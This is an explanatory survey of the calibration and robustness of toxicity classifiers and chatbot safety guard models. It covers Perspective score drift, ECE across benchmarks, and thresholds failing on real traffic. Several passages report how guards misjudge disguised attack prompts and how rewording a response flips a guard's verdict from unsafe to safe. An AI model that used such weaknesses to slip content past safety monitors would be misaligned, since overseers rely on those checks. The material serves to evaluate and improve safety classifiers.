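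The classifier ranked tweets much better than it estimated probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.899, but its Brier score on held-out tweets was 0.25, the same as giving every tweet a score of 0.5. Recalibrating on the labelled tweets reduced the Brier score to 0.06. Much of that gain comes simply from lowering the toxicity scores, since so few of the tweets were toxic.

Label shift could explain a gap of this size. If 10% of the tweets were toxic, a score of 0.7 calibrated on data that was half toxic would correspond to a probability of 0.21. But the strictest of the five annotators found more than eight times as many toxic tweets as the most lenient, so part of the gap may come from a different idea of toxicity. The drop in AUROC from 0.97 doesn't show which explanation is right, because sampling equally from every score band removes most of the easy cases, which would lower AUROC even under pure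 label shift.

Vidgen and colleagues believed that Jigsaw normalised on an even split mainly to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff for moderation each time it updated the model. That is a sensible aim for a moderation service, and it doesn't require the scores to be probabilities on any platform.

### The same sentences, scored again

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded insults change. But users could not request a particular version, and Jigsaw published no log of changes. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

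Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by sending old text back to the service. In February 2023 they rescored all of *RealToxicityPrompts*, which came with scores from before September 2020. Gehman and colleagues had built that dataset by taking 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and cutting each sentence in half, so that the first half could serve as a prompt for a language model.

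| Score of the whole sentence | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% decrease, although these two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. If Jigsaw had only compressed the scale, prompts could have crossed the threshold in only one direction. The order of the texts must therefore have changed as well, so no new threshold on the 2023 scores would reproduce the 2020 labels.

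The texts were identical and only the scorer changed, so this change is not a dataset shift. It may still reflect a concept shift, if Jigsaw retrained on newer judgements of what is toxic. The scores alone can't show which version was closer to what readers thought at the time.

The table probably overstates the drift on ordinary web text. A quarter of the sentences were chosen because the old version scored them above 0.75, and choosing this way collects texts that the old version overrated. Any new version with different errors would score many of them lower. But selection can't explain all of the drift. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, and nobody had selected that output by score. Its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6% only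 months after publication. The UDDIA paper had compared the method with older ones using scores carried over from 2021. When one version of Perspective scored all the methods, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had in the paper.

The drift also changed the rankings on HELM, a prominent benchmark to which Stanford researchers keep adding models. HELM has each model continue the same 1,000 prompts and reports the share of continuations that Perspective scores as toxic. It scored each model only once, when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, about six months after HELM began, and found that the toxic share changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places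 even though its share was unchanged, because other models had moved ahead of it. The least toxic models hardly moved in the rankings.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the texts in a comparison at the same time. They also advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts, so that changes in its scores would reveal an update to the classifier. Neither will be possible with Perspective after December. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use those texts to compare a successor with Perspective, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for a new model's output.

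### Other languages, communities and definitions

When a toxicity classifier is used on a new platform, the kind of text, the share of it that is toxic and the definition of toxicity often change together, so a single error rate rarely shows which change caused the errors. Some of Perspective's failures are clear enough to attribute to a particular change.

The best-known failure of Jigsaw's toxicity scorer is a case of covariate shift. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training set, in which most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. The right label for "I am a gay man" is the same on every forum, but harmless uses of "gay" are the norm where gay people talk about their own lives, and such uses were rare in the training set.

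Differences between languages look like covariate shift too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. At any threshold between those values, a filter would remove the English insult and leave the Hindi one. One example doesn't show how common such gaps are. Nogara and colleagues studied a larger body of text and found the opposite error, with German rated more toxic than comparable content in other languages. If the content is comparable, a platform that uses one threshold everywhere will remove more of what its German users write.

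Concept shift is easiest to see when different people judge the same comments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Because the comments were drawn at random, these differences come from the readers rather than the comments. Tuning a classifier such as Perspective to the individual improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Jigsaw also lists research of its own in which raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity.

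Perspective also gave too high a score to reclaimed slurs and to replies that quote abuse to oppose it. It received only a short text, with no information about who was speaking or to whom, so for Perspective this was concept shift. Adding context could turn it into covariate shift.

Gervais and colleagues, whose work Hartmann and colleagues cite, compared Perspective with human coding of political incivility in congressional tweets. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. This low score could reflect concept shift, low prevalence, or both. Incivility and toxicity are different things, and a politician can be uncivil in polite language. But F1 also falls when the target is rare. The filter in the previous section's example, with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, has an F1 of only 0.41 at 2% prevalence, even without concept shift. Changing the threshold alone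 could not raise the F1 score above 0.33, because the search had already covered every threshold.

Perspective also flagged one dialect, African-American English, disproportionately often. The cause could be too few examples of the dialect in the training data (covariate shift), or raters who misread it and so labelled the training data wrongly. Hartmann and colleagues explain that nobody outside Jigsaw can tell which, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or how they labelled the data.

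### Seven classifiers on the same comments

Perspective was a single closed model that kept changing. Open classifiers stay fixed, so researchers can use them to test how much results depend on the choice of classifier and threshold. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) ran seven of them on 1.25 million comments from news sites, each labelled by several raters. By majority vote, the raters judged 7.6% of the comments toxic. Yue ran each classifier at its usual threshold, then at one that flagged the same share of comments as the raters did. The table gives agreement with the raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A single rater's kappa with the majority of the other raters is 0.43.

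| Classifier | Training text | Flagged, usual threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Kappa, usual | Kappa, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Wikipedia talk pages | 3.8% | 35% | 1.2% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Dynabench hate | hate speech from Dynabench | 6.6% | 16% | 5.8% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| CardiffNLP offensive | tweets | 15.5% | 77% | 10.4% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| IMSYPP | YouTube comments | 37.3% | 88% | 33.1% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
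| martin-ha DistilBERT | these news comments | 5.2% | 50% | 1.5% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Detoxify-unbiased | these news comments | 7.0% | 70% | 1.8% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| s-nlp RoBERTa | three Jigsaw datasets, including these comments | 8.3% | 76% | 2.7% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At their usual thresholds, the classifiers differ almost tenfold in how much of the same text they flag. The three trained on comments from this source flag between 5.2% and 8.3%, close to the raters' share. Some of the test comments were probably in their training data, which would inflate this agreement. The other four flag between half and five times the raters' share.

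Matching the flag rates helps most where the threshold was furthest off. IMSYPP's kappa doubles and its false positive rate falls from 33.1% to 4.5%. But its true positive rate also falls, from 88% to 45%, because the new threshold flags fewer comments without changing how the model ranks them. The Dynabench model doesn't improve, because its flag rate was nearly right to begin with. It still missed 84% of the toxic comments, a problem an operator would not have noticed by checking only the share of comments flagged.

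Matching the share of comments that classifiers flag can also correct a research estimate. Earlier researchers reported from Perspective scores that longer conversations are more toxic, and used Detoxify and IMSYPP as checks. Based on the raters' labels, the toxic share of comments rises by 0.32 percentage points each time an article's comment section doubles in size. The estimated rise is 0.15 points with Detoxify and 1.58 with IMSYPP at their usual thresholds, but 0.32 and 0.34 after adjusting the thresholds so that each flags 7.6% of comments.

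The repair doesn't extend to every question about the same comments. For single reply threads, the raters' labels show a rise of 0.15 points per doubling, while IMSYPP at the matched flag rate shows a fall of 0.20. Yue also compared the 14 news sites in the collection. The raters' labels put 74 pairs of sites in a clear order by their share of toxic comments, and the Dynabench model at the matched rate reverses 19 of them. Changing the overall flag rate can't help if a classifier's errors fall more heavily on one site, or one part of a conversation, than on another. (Matching also requires somebody to know the true prevalence, which here came from the raters.)

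Even at matched flag rates, how well a classifier performs depends heavily on the source of the text. Detoxify's kappa is 0.50 on the news comments but 0.91 on Wikipedia talk pages, the kind of text it was built on, perhaps including some of the same comments. The Dynabench model rises from 0.11 on the news comments to 0.73 on posts from the social network Gab, where raters had labelled hate speech, the concept it was trained to detect. The s-nlp RoBERTa model falls from 0.71 on the news comments to 0.42 on conversations between people and chatbots. The exact differences mean little because kappa depends on prevalence, which ranges from 7.6% to 43.3% across these collections, but no single classifier is the best choice everywhere.

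Large language models will probably replace Perspective, and Yue finds a new source of error in them. When asked whether each comment was toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of the news comments and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27%. The word "you" caused many of the false alarms. Among comments that the raters called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more, while a single rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

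This kind of error makes the false positive rate depend on how people talk to each other. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity therefore rises with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, although it falls slightly under the raters' labels. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, with a threshold set to match the raters' flag rate, it still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words 5.1 times as often as those with none. A site made up mostly of arguments between users would get more false positives than one made up mostly of reactions to articles, even if its users were no ruder.

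### The case for toxicity scores

Perspective still ranked the election tweets well enough to be useful to a team that reads the highest-scoring comments first. A fixed threshold can also work for relative comparisons when there is plenty of text. Vidgen and colleagues plotted the abuse aimed at Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets during the campaign, and found that a threshold of 0.8 showed much the same pattern over time as recalibrated probabilities. The patterns differed for Ivan Lewis, who received 3,700 tweets. Only two of his tweets scored above 0.8 and ten scored above 0.7, so the choice of threshold determined both how much abuse he seemed to receive and when.

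According to Hartmann and colleagues, Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in real-world conditions but still outperformed the models that academic researchers had built for the purpose. Hartmann and colleagues also qualify their own criticism, noting that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and evaluations of the model's bias, and that closed competitors may be no better.

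Hua and colleagues validated thresholds for particular collections of text and particular tasks, and Jigsaw gave its own guidance. Problems arose when other researchers reused a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7 on new material without checking it, often without reporting which one they had used. Classifiers can do very well on text from the source they were trained on. On the 14 news sites, the three classifiers trained on that source reversed at most one of the 74 pairs that raters had ordered.

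## Can the probabilities of chatbot safety classifiers be trusted on new kinds of text?

A guard model classifies text that Perspective was not built for, such as a request for help with a crime, a chatbot's refusal, or a prompt disguised to get past a filter. Its score depends only on the difference between the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". A difference of 2.2 in favour of "unsafe" gives a probability of 0.90, 4.6 gives 0.99, and 6.9 gives 0.999.

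### Why the scores crowd towards 0 and 1

Developers usually fine-tune guards on hard labels, which mark each text as either safe or unsafe. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the guard assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999, so training keeps pushing the probability toward 1 even on examples that the guard already classifies correctly. If a borderline prompt appeared a hundred times in the training data, 60 times with the label "unsafe", the loss would be lowest when the guard gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.60. But most texts appear once, with one label, and a model with billions of parameters can fit nearly all of them, so it can learn to assign probabilities near 0 or 1 even to borderline texts.

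Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, add that training a guard with a loss on a single word lets it rely on any feature that separates the two labels in the training data, including a particular phrase. They showed prompts to several guards a piece at a time. The probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even when the phrase was a poor guide to whether the whole prompt was harmful.

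Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and their scores can be even more extreme. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines one that gives 99.8% of its scores as 0 or 1. Presumably the reasoning almost always settles the verdict before the guard gives it. A recalibration map can't help much here because it can't separate texts that have the same score.

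Training on labels doesn't always have this result. The same paper presents a guard that outputs only a label and has an ECE of 4.3%. Its mean confidence is 89.5% on text, where its accuracy is 84.7%, and 83.5% on images, where its accuracy is 79.9%. The guard is therefore overconfident by about 5 points on text and 4 on images, but its confidence is lower on images, where it is less accurate. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses no hard labels. It trains a guard to predict probabilities derived from the output distribution of the chatbot it protects, given the first few tokens of a response. But it also measures calibration against such probabilities, so a good result doesn't show agreement with human judgements of harm.

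### Nine guards, twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of guards' calibration. They tested nine open guard models on twelve datasets. All nine judged chatbots' responses, and six also judged users' prompts. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of three guards on the seven main prompt sets.

| Prompt set | Share unsafe | Llama-Guard | Llama-Guard3 | WildGuard |
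|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 9.0% | 13.9% | 33.8% |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 11.0% | 14.5% | 19.8% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 32.6% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Aegis | 65% | 29.6% | 33.4% | 12.0% |
| XSTest | 44% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 68.1% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 28.6% | 20.5% | 19.7% |

Of the six guards, Llama-Guard has the lowest ECE on the OpenAI set and the highest on HarmBench, and the reverse is true of WildGuard. A developer who picked the best-calibrated guard on one of these sets would have picked the worst one for the other. The averages don't show this reversal. WildGuard has the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge has the lowest on responses, at 11.4%.

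Liu and colleagues blame overconfidence for much of the error. On WildGuardMix prompts, most predictions from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. However, MD-Judge and two Aegis guards were not generally overconfident.

On prompts that attackers had disguised, the six guards had an expected calibration error (ECE) of between 34.9% and 69.3%. WildGuard had the lowest, and most of its ECE came from underconfidence. Its F1 score on the same prompts was 92.8%, which means that at most 13.4% of its decisions were wrong. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong decisions, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from cases where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied.

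Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. Liu and colleagues took one set of responses to attacks and grouped them by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama-Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers from Solar. This may be because Llama-Guard's developers trained it on responses from Llama models. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so the exact order means little. In a further test with GPT-4, every guard had an ECE of 0.0%, because GPT-4 refused the requests and clear refusals are easy to classify. An operator who replaces one chatbot with another therefore changes the guard's domain, even if users send the same prompts.

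### Two cheap repairs

Temperature scaling and contextual calibration both work on the difference *d* between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". Temperature scaling divides it by *T*, while contextual calibration adds a constant, which it gets by showing the guard a blank input:

$$d_{\text{temperature}} = \frac{d}{T}, \qquad d_{\text{contextual}} = d + \log\frac{p_{\text{blank}}(\text{safe})}{p_{\text{blank}}(\text{unsafe})}$$

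With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of *d*, so temperature scaling doesn't change any decision made at a threshold of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues chose a temperature *T* for each guard on XSTest, a small labelled set that includes safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, and applied it to the other datasets. The gains were modest for Llama-Guard, whose average ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3% on prompts and from 22.7% to 19.4% on responses, while MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test data lowered ECE more. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE was 28.6% without scaling, 26.0% with the XSTest temperature and 19.9% with one fitted on other WildGuardMix examples. For Llama-Guard3 on WildGuardMix responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while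 the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports much larger gains. Hu asked six general-purpose language models to flag harmful items from seven benchmarks, and fitting a single temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Gemma-2-9B's ECE fell from 16.9% to 3.7%. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so the test included no new benchmarks. Pooling also lets opposite errors on different benchmarks cancel out.

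Contextual calibration needs no labels. It assumes that a blank prompt contains no evidence of safety or harm, so any difference between the probabilities the guard gives the two answers must be bias. When the prompt is a single space, Llama-Guard gives a 75.5% probability that it is safe. The correction multiplies the odds of harm on every real prompt by 75.5/24.5, or about 3, so a harm score of 0.30 becomes 0.57.

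This method has the same form as the prior-odds correction for label shift, except that its multiplier comes from a blank input rather than from the prevalence in either domain. It can change scores drastically when the blank input is a poor guide. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of harm by about 200, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI set, where most are safe.

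Contextual calibration lowered the other five guards' average ECE over the seven prompt sets by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On responses, it made calibration worse for seven of the nine guards and almost tripled MD-Judge's average ECE, to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input doesn't represent a long exchange between a user and a chatbot well.

### Newer guards

Lek and colleagues tested thirteen guards, most of them newer, on seven datasets that they had held out of their own model's training. Every guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.1% or less on the XSTest responses, but at least 16% on some other dataset. The ECE of Qwen3Guard 8B, the best of the thirteen at ranking, ranged from 3.2% to 26.9%, and that of Llama Guard 4 from 3.4% to 27.1%.

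These ECE values are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, even for the same guard and dataset. On the OpenAI set, WildGuard's ECE is 20.6% in the newer study and 33.8% in the older one, and Llama Guard 3's is 7.1% instead of 13.9%. Details such as the number of bins and the treatment of long texts may explain the differences. Still, in both studies, a guard's ECE varies severalfold from one dataset to the next.

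Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption leads to better predictions, so a single phrase should matter less. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE of the thirteen models, 8.75%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Its ECE on the OpenAI set is still 16.0%.

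There is less evidence about calibration across languages. Hu's items are all in English, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Lek and colleagues report ECE separately for each language. None of the three studies can therefore show whether a guard's score of 0.9 means the same in Hindi as in English.

### Same meaning, different score

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether safety classifiers' scores change when a response is reworded. They had a small language model paraphrase chatbot responses, then used six classifiers to estimate the probability that each paraphrase was safe. One classifier gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations."

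Paraphrasing changed the guards' verdicts much more often when they had rated the original response unsafe. When a guard had given the original a score of 0.25 or less, it rated at least one paraphrase safe, with a score above the 0.5 threshold, in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. When the original had scored at least 0.75, a paraphrase fell below the threshold in fewer than 1% of cases.

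Some of these paraphrases probably changed the meaning. The language model that checked them was right in only 64% of the cases where it classified two sentences as equivalent, unless Pinneri and Louizos also required it to be confident. In one of their examples, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" scored 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. Many readers would find the second more hostile. But equivalent sentences still received different scores in a set of refusals that Pinneri and Louizos checked by hand. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" averaged 0.98 across prompts, but after at least one prompt its score differed from another refusal's by 0.96.

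Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all the paraphrases of a response the same score, without using any new labels. On BeaverTails, a set of labelled chatbot responses, the ECE of Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 25.6% to 18.3%, but that of Granite Guardian 8B rose from 8.7% to 12.7%. Pinneri and Louizos see a deep connection between consistency and calibration. Their results fit a weaker claim, that this training helped the guards that were badly calibrated and hurt the two that were not. A guard can be consistent and still badly calibrated, for example if it gives every text a score of 0.9 when few of the texts are harmful. Temperature scaling can't stop paraphrases from crossing the 0.5 threshold, because it never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

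A guard's score for a response can also depend on the prompt, even when the correct label stays the same. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the average probability of harm rose by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and 0.29 for WildGuard, but by only 0.01 for ShieldGemma, which has a separate instruction for judging responses. Qwen3Guard's false positive rate on these responses was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. If that difference held in general, and a chatbot refused every harmful request, an increase in the share of harmful requests from 10% to 50% would raise Qwen3Guard's false positive rate on its responses by about 17 points.

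### Failure without a drop in confidence

A classifier may stay confident on unfamiliar inputs, so an operator cannot rely on falling confidence as an alarm. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings (the vectors that represent each text), then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model. AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, or chance, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its wrong decisions.

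A logistic regression classifier can remain confident even when noise makes it wrong half the time. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The sign of the sum determines the label, and its distance from zero determines the confidence. Noise can flip the sign without moving the sum closer to zero.

The experiment provides little evidence of how often such failures happen. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused the collapse as a drift of about one degree. But by their own formula for random noise, a magnitude of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to a vector 0.6 times as long as the embedding, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. That is a large disturbance, and real model updates may look nothing like random noise. They also didn't test new text or a fine-tuned guard model. The warning about monitoring still applies, because confidence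 can stay high after a classifier can no longer rank harmful text above safe text.

### Miscalibration or disagreement?

Suppose a guard applies its own safety policy perfectly and with complete confidence, but a benchmark's labellers followed a different policy and disagree with the guard on 20% of the texts. The guard's measured ECE is then 20%, and it looks overconfident. Policy differences must explain some of the variation between datasets, because the datasets define harm differently. HarmBench, for example, includes requests for copyrighted text, which a safety policy may or may not treat as harmful. The mismatch is clearer for ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm. It missed half of the harmful items in Hu's test, including most of those from BeaverTails. Liu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its policy didn't match the datasets.

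The share of harmful prompts also varies between benchmarks. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain no safe prompts, so a guard that gave every prompt a 100% probability of being unsafe would have an ECE of zero on both. Llama-Guard's ECE of 68.1% on HarmBench shows that it gave harmful prompts far too low a probability of harm, but we can't infer from it whether 90% of the prompts that Llama-Guard scores at 0.9 in ordinary traffic are harmful.

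Hu took about 200 items from each benchmark, roughly half of them harmful, which removes most of the differences in prevalence. The ECE of the general-purpose models still varied widely. For OLMo-2-7B it was 3.9% on items from Aegis and 44.6% on items from BeaverTails, and for Qwen2.5-7B it ranged from 10.5% to 30.3%. Hu gives only averages for the dedicated guards, from 7.6% to 17.8%. So prevalence can't fully explain the variation in ECE, at least for the general-purpose models.

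Hu had two other language models relabel 150 of the items according to each benchmark's own policy, and their labels mostly matched the originals. Agreement was lowest on Aegis, where OLMo was best calibrated, and high on BeaverTails, where four of the six models had their worst ECE. This suggests that careless labelling is not the main cause, though the check covered only 25 items per benchmark. A mismatch between policies is harder to rule out, because the models under test received one general instruction for all seven benchmarks, while each benchmark kept its own definition of harm.

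The experiments that hold the label fixed give better evidence that the scores themselves are unstable. A safe response is still safe when paired with a different prompt, and a refusal is still a refusal when reworded, so differences in policy can't explain why those scores move. These experiments don't measure how much of the ECE on a given benchmark comes from this instability.

To separate miscalibration from disagreement over policy, someone would have to label the same texts twice, once under the guard's policy and once under the benchmark's. The ECE against the first set of labels would measure miscalibration alone, and the change in ECE between the two sets would show the effect of the disagreement. *UniGuard* (2026) partly does this by treating cases where the verdict depends on a user-supplied policy separately from cases where the content is new. The distinction matters in practice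 because an operator whose guard follows the wrong policy needs to change its instructions or retrain it, and a new temperature would only lower the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers.

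## Does a threshold keep its false alarm rate when the traffic changes?

An operator who doesn't trust a scorer's probabilities can set the threshold from a false alarm budget instead. For a budget of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores in a sample of harmless texts, so no harmful examples are needed. Tehabsim and colleagues write this quantile rule as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

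where *α* is the budget, *C* is the sample of harmless texts and *Q* is the quantile of their scores.

If a threshold is set to allow false alarms on 5% of 200 harmless texts, it falls at about the tenth-highest score. The scores of the other 190 texts don't matter as long as they stay below it. The false alarm rate in a new domain therefore depends only on what share of its harmless texts reach that threshold.

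Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have the same spread around a mean of 3. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 1.645. In a new domain, all scores might be half a standard deviation higher or lower.

| | Source | All scores 0.5 higher | All scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
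| True positive rate | 91% | 97% | 80% |

Stricter budgets are more fragile. With a 1% budget, the same rise in scores would more than triple the false positive rate, to 3.4%.

A threshold's false alarm rate can also change when developers update a language model and keep an old activation probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe, its 1% threshold and the prompts unchanged while replacing the model whose activations the probe reads. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In 90% of 63 comparisons from the study's second phase, the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts after the update were enough to account for the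 change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

Shire and Kim could restore the rate by scoring their old harmless prompts with the new model and applying the quantile rule again. That repair relies on the old prompts still representing the traffic. Luo and colleagues separate the two things that can go wrong when they may not:

$$\big|\text{FPR}_Q - \alpha\big| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} \;+\; \sup_t \big|F_Q(t) - F_P(t)\big|$$

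Here *m* is the number of harmless texts in the sample, *F*(*t*) is the share of a domain's harmless texts that score at or below *t*, and the bound holds with probability 1 − *δ*. The first term is sampling error, and the second is the largest gap between the two domains' *F*(*t*) at any *t*. A larger sample from the old domain shrinks only the first term. The bound is loose, since the first term alone is 0.06 for 500 texts at 95% confidence.

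### From curated instructions to real users

Developers often set thresholds on curated prompts because these are easy to get and reliably harmless. Tehabsim and colleagues tested such thresholds on real chatbot traffic. They set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and applied them to 500 harmless prompts from each of two traffic collections, ToxicChat and WildChat.

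The table gives the false positive rate on ToxicChat for five detectors, each run on four chat models. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. The linear probe is a standard activation probe. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states, and windowed perplexity measures how improbable stretches of the text are.

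| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the twenty rates are above 5%. Some of the excess could be due to chance, because 200 prompts give only a rough estimate of the 95th percentile. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that sampling error alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates exceed that. On WildChat, the rate again exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations.

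Part of the explanation applies only to MTK and the linear probe. Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 harmless prompts used to build them. The test excluded those prompts, but other Dolly prompts were similar enough to get low scores, which put the threshold too low. However, GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use Dolly as reference data, and they also exceeded the allowed false positive rate on all four models. Tehabsim and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations: attempts in WildChat to defeat the chatbot's safety training, and the small size of the Dolly sample. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of such attempts made little difference, and for MTK, an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower false positive rate than the Dolly sample did.

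Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detectors then caught fewer disguised harmful prompts. On Llama-2, the average share caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0% for MTK and from 95.4% to 70.5% for the linear probe. On Vicuna, the linear probe's share fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The earlier, higher figures had come with several times as many false alarms on real traffic as a 5% false positive rate allows. When the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on real prompts, no detector that reads the model's internals caught more than 41.6% on average.

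HiddenDetect on Mistral was the only combination to stay within the allowed false alarm rate on both collections, but it caught just 3.7% of the harmful prompts. Its AUROC was only 0.63, so even with a new threshold it caught just 9.4%.

Harmless prompts that sound dangerous also raise the false positive rate. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a probe's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on harmless prompts from one collection, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest. The rate rose to 27%. For probes fitted on one language model and carried over to another, it was 31%. When they set the threshold on half of the XSTest safe prompts, the rate on the other half was about 5%.

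Alpman and Altun point out that this last result would hold for any score, even a useless one, because the two halves come from the same source. A correct false positive rate therefore does not measure how much harm a filter catches. At the reset threshold, one kind of carried-over probe caught 81.1% of the unsafe prompts and another caught 50.7%.

A threshold that produces no false alarms on its calibration sample can also produce them on new traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail for AI agents that relies on text similarity. The guardrail raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies for either model tested, but on 192 replies to new legitimate tasks, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. The request templates and the source material's format had both changed, so the test can't show which change caused the alarms.

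### Twenty kinds of regulation

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder change than the move from curated instructions to chatbot traffic. It used short cases from 20 domains, such as data protection, health privacy and financial regulation. Each case contains a rule and a scenario that complies with it or violates it. All the cases come from one collection and follow one template.

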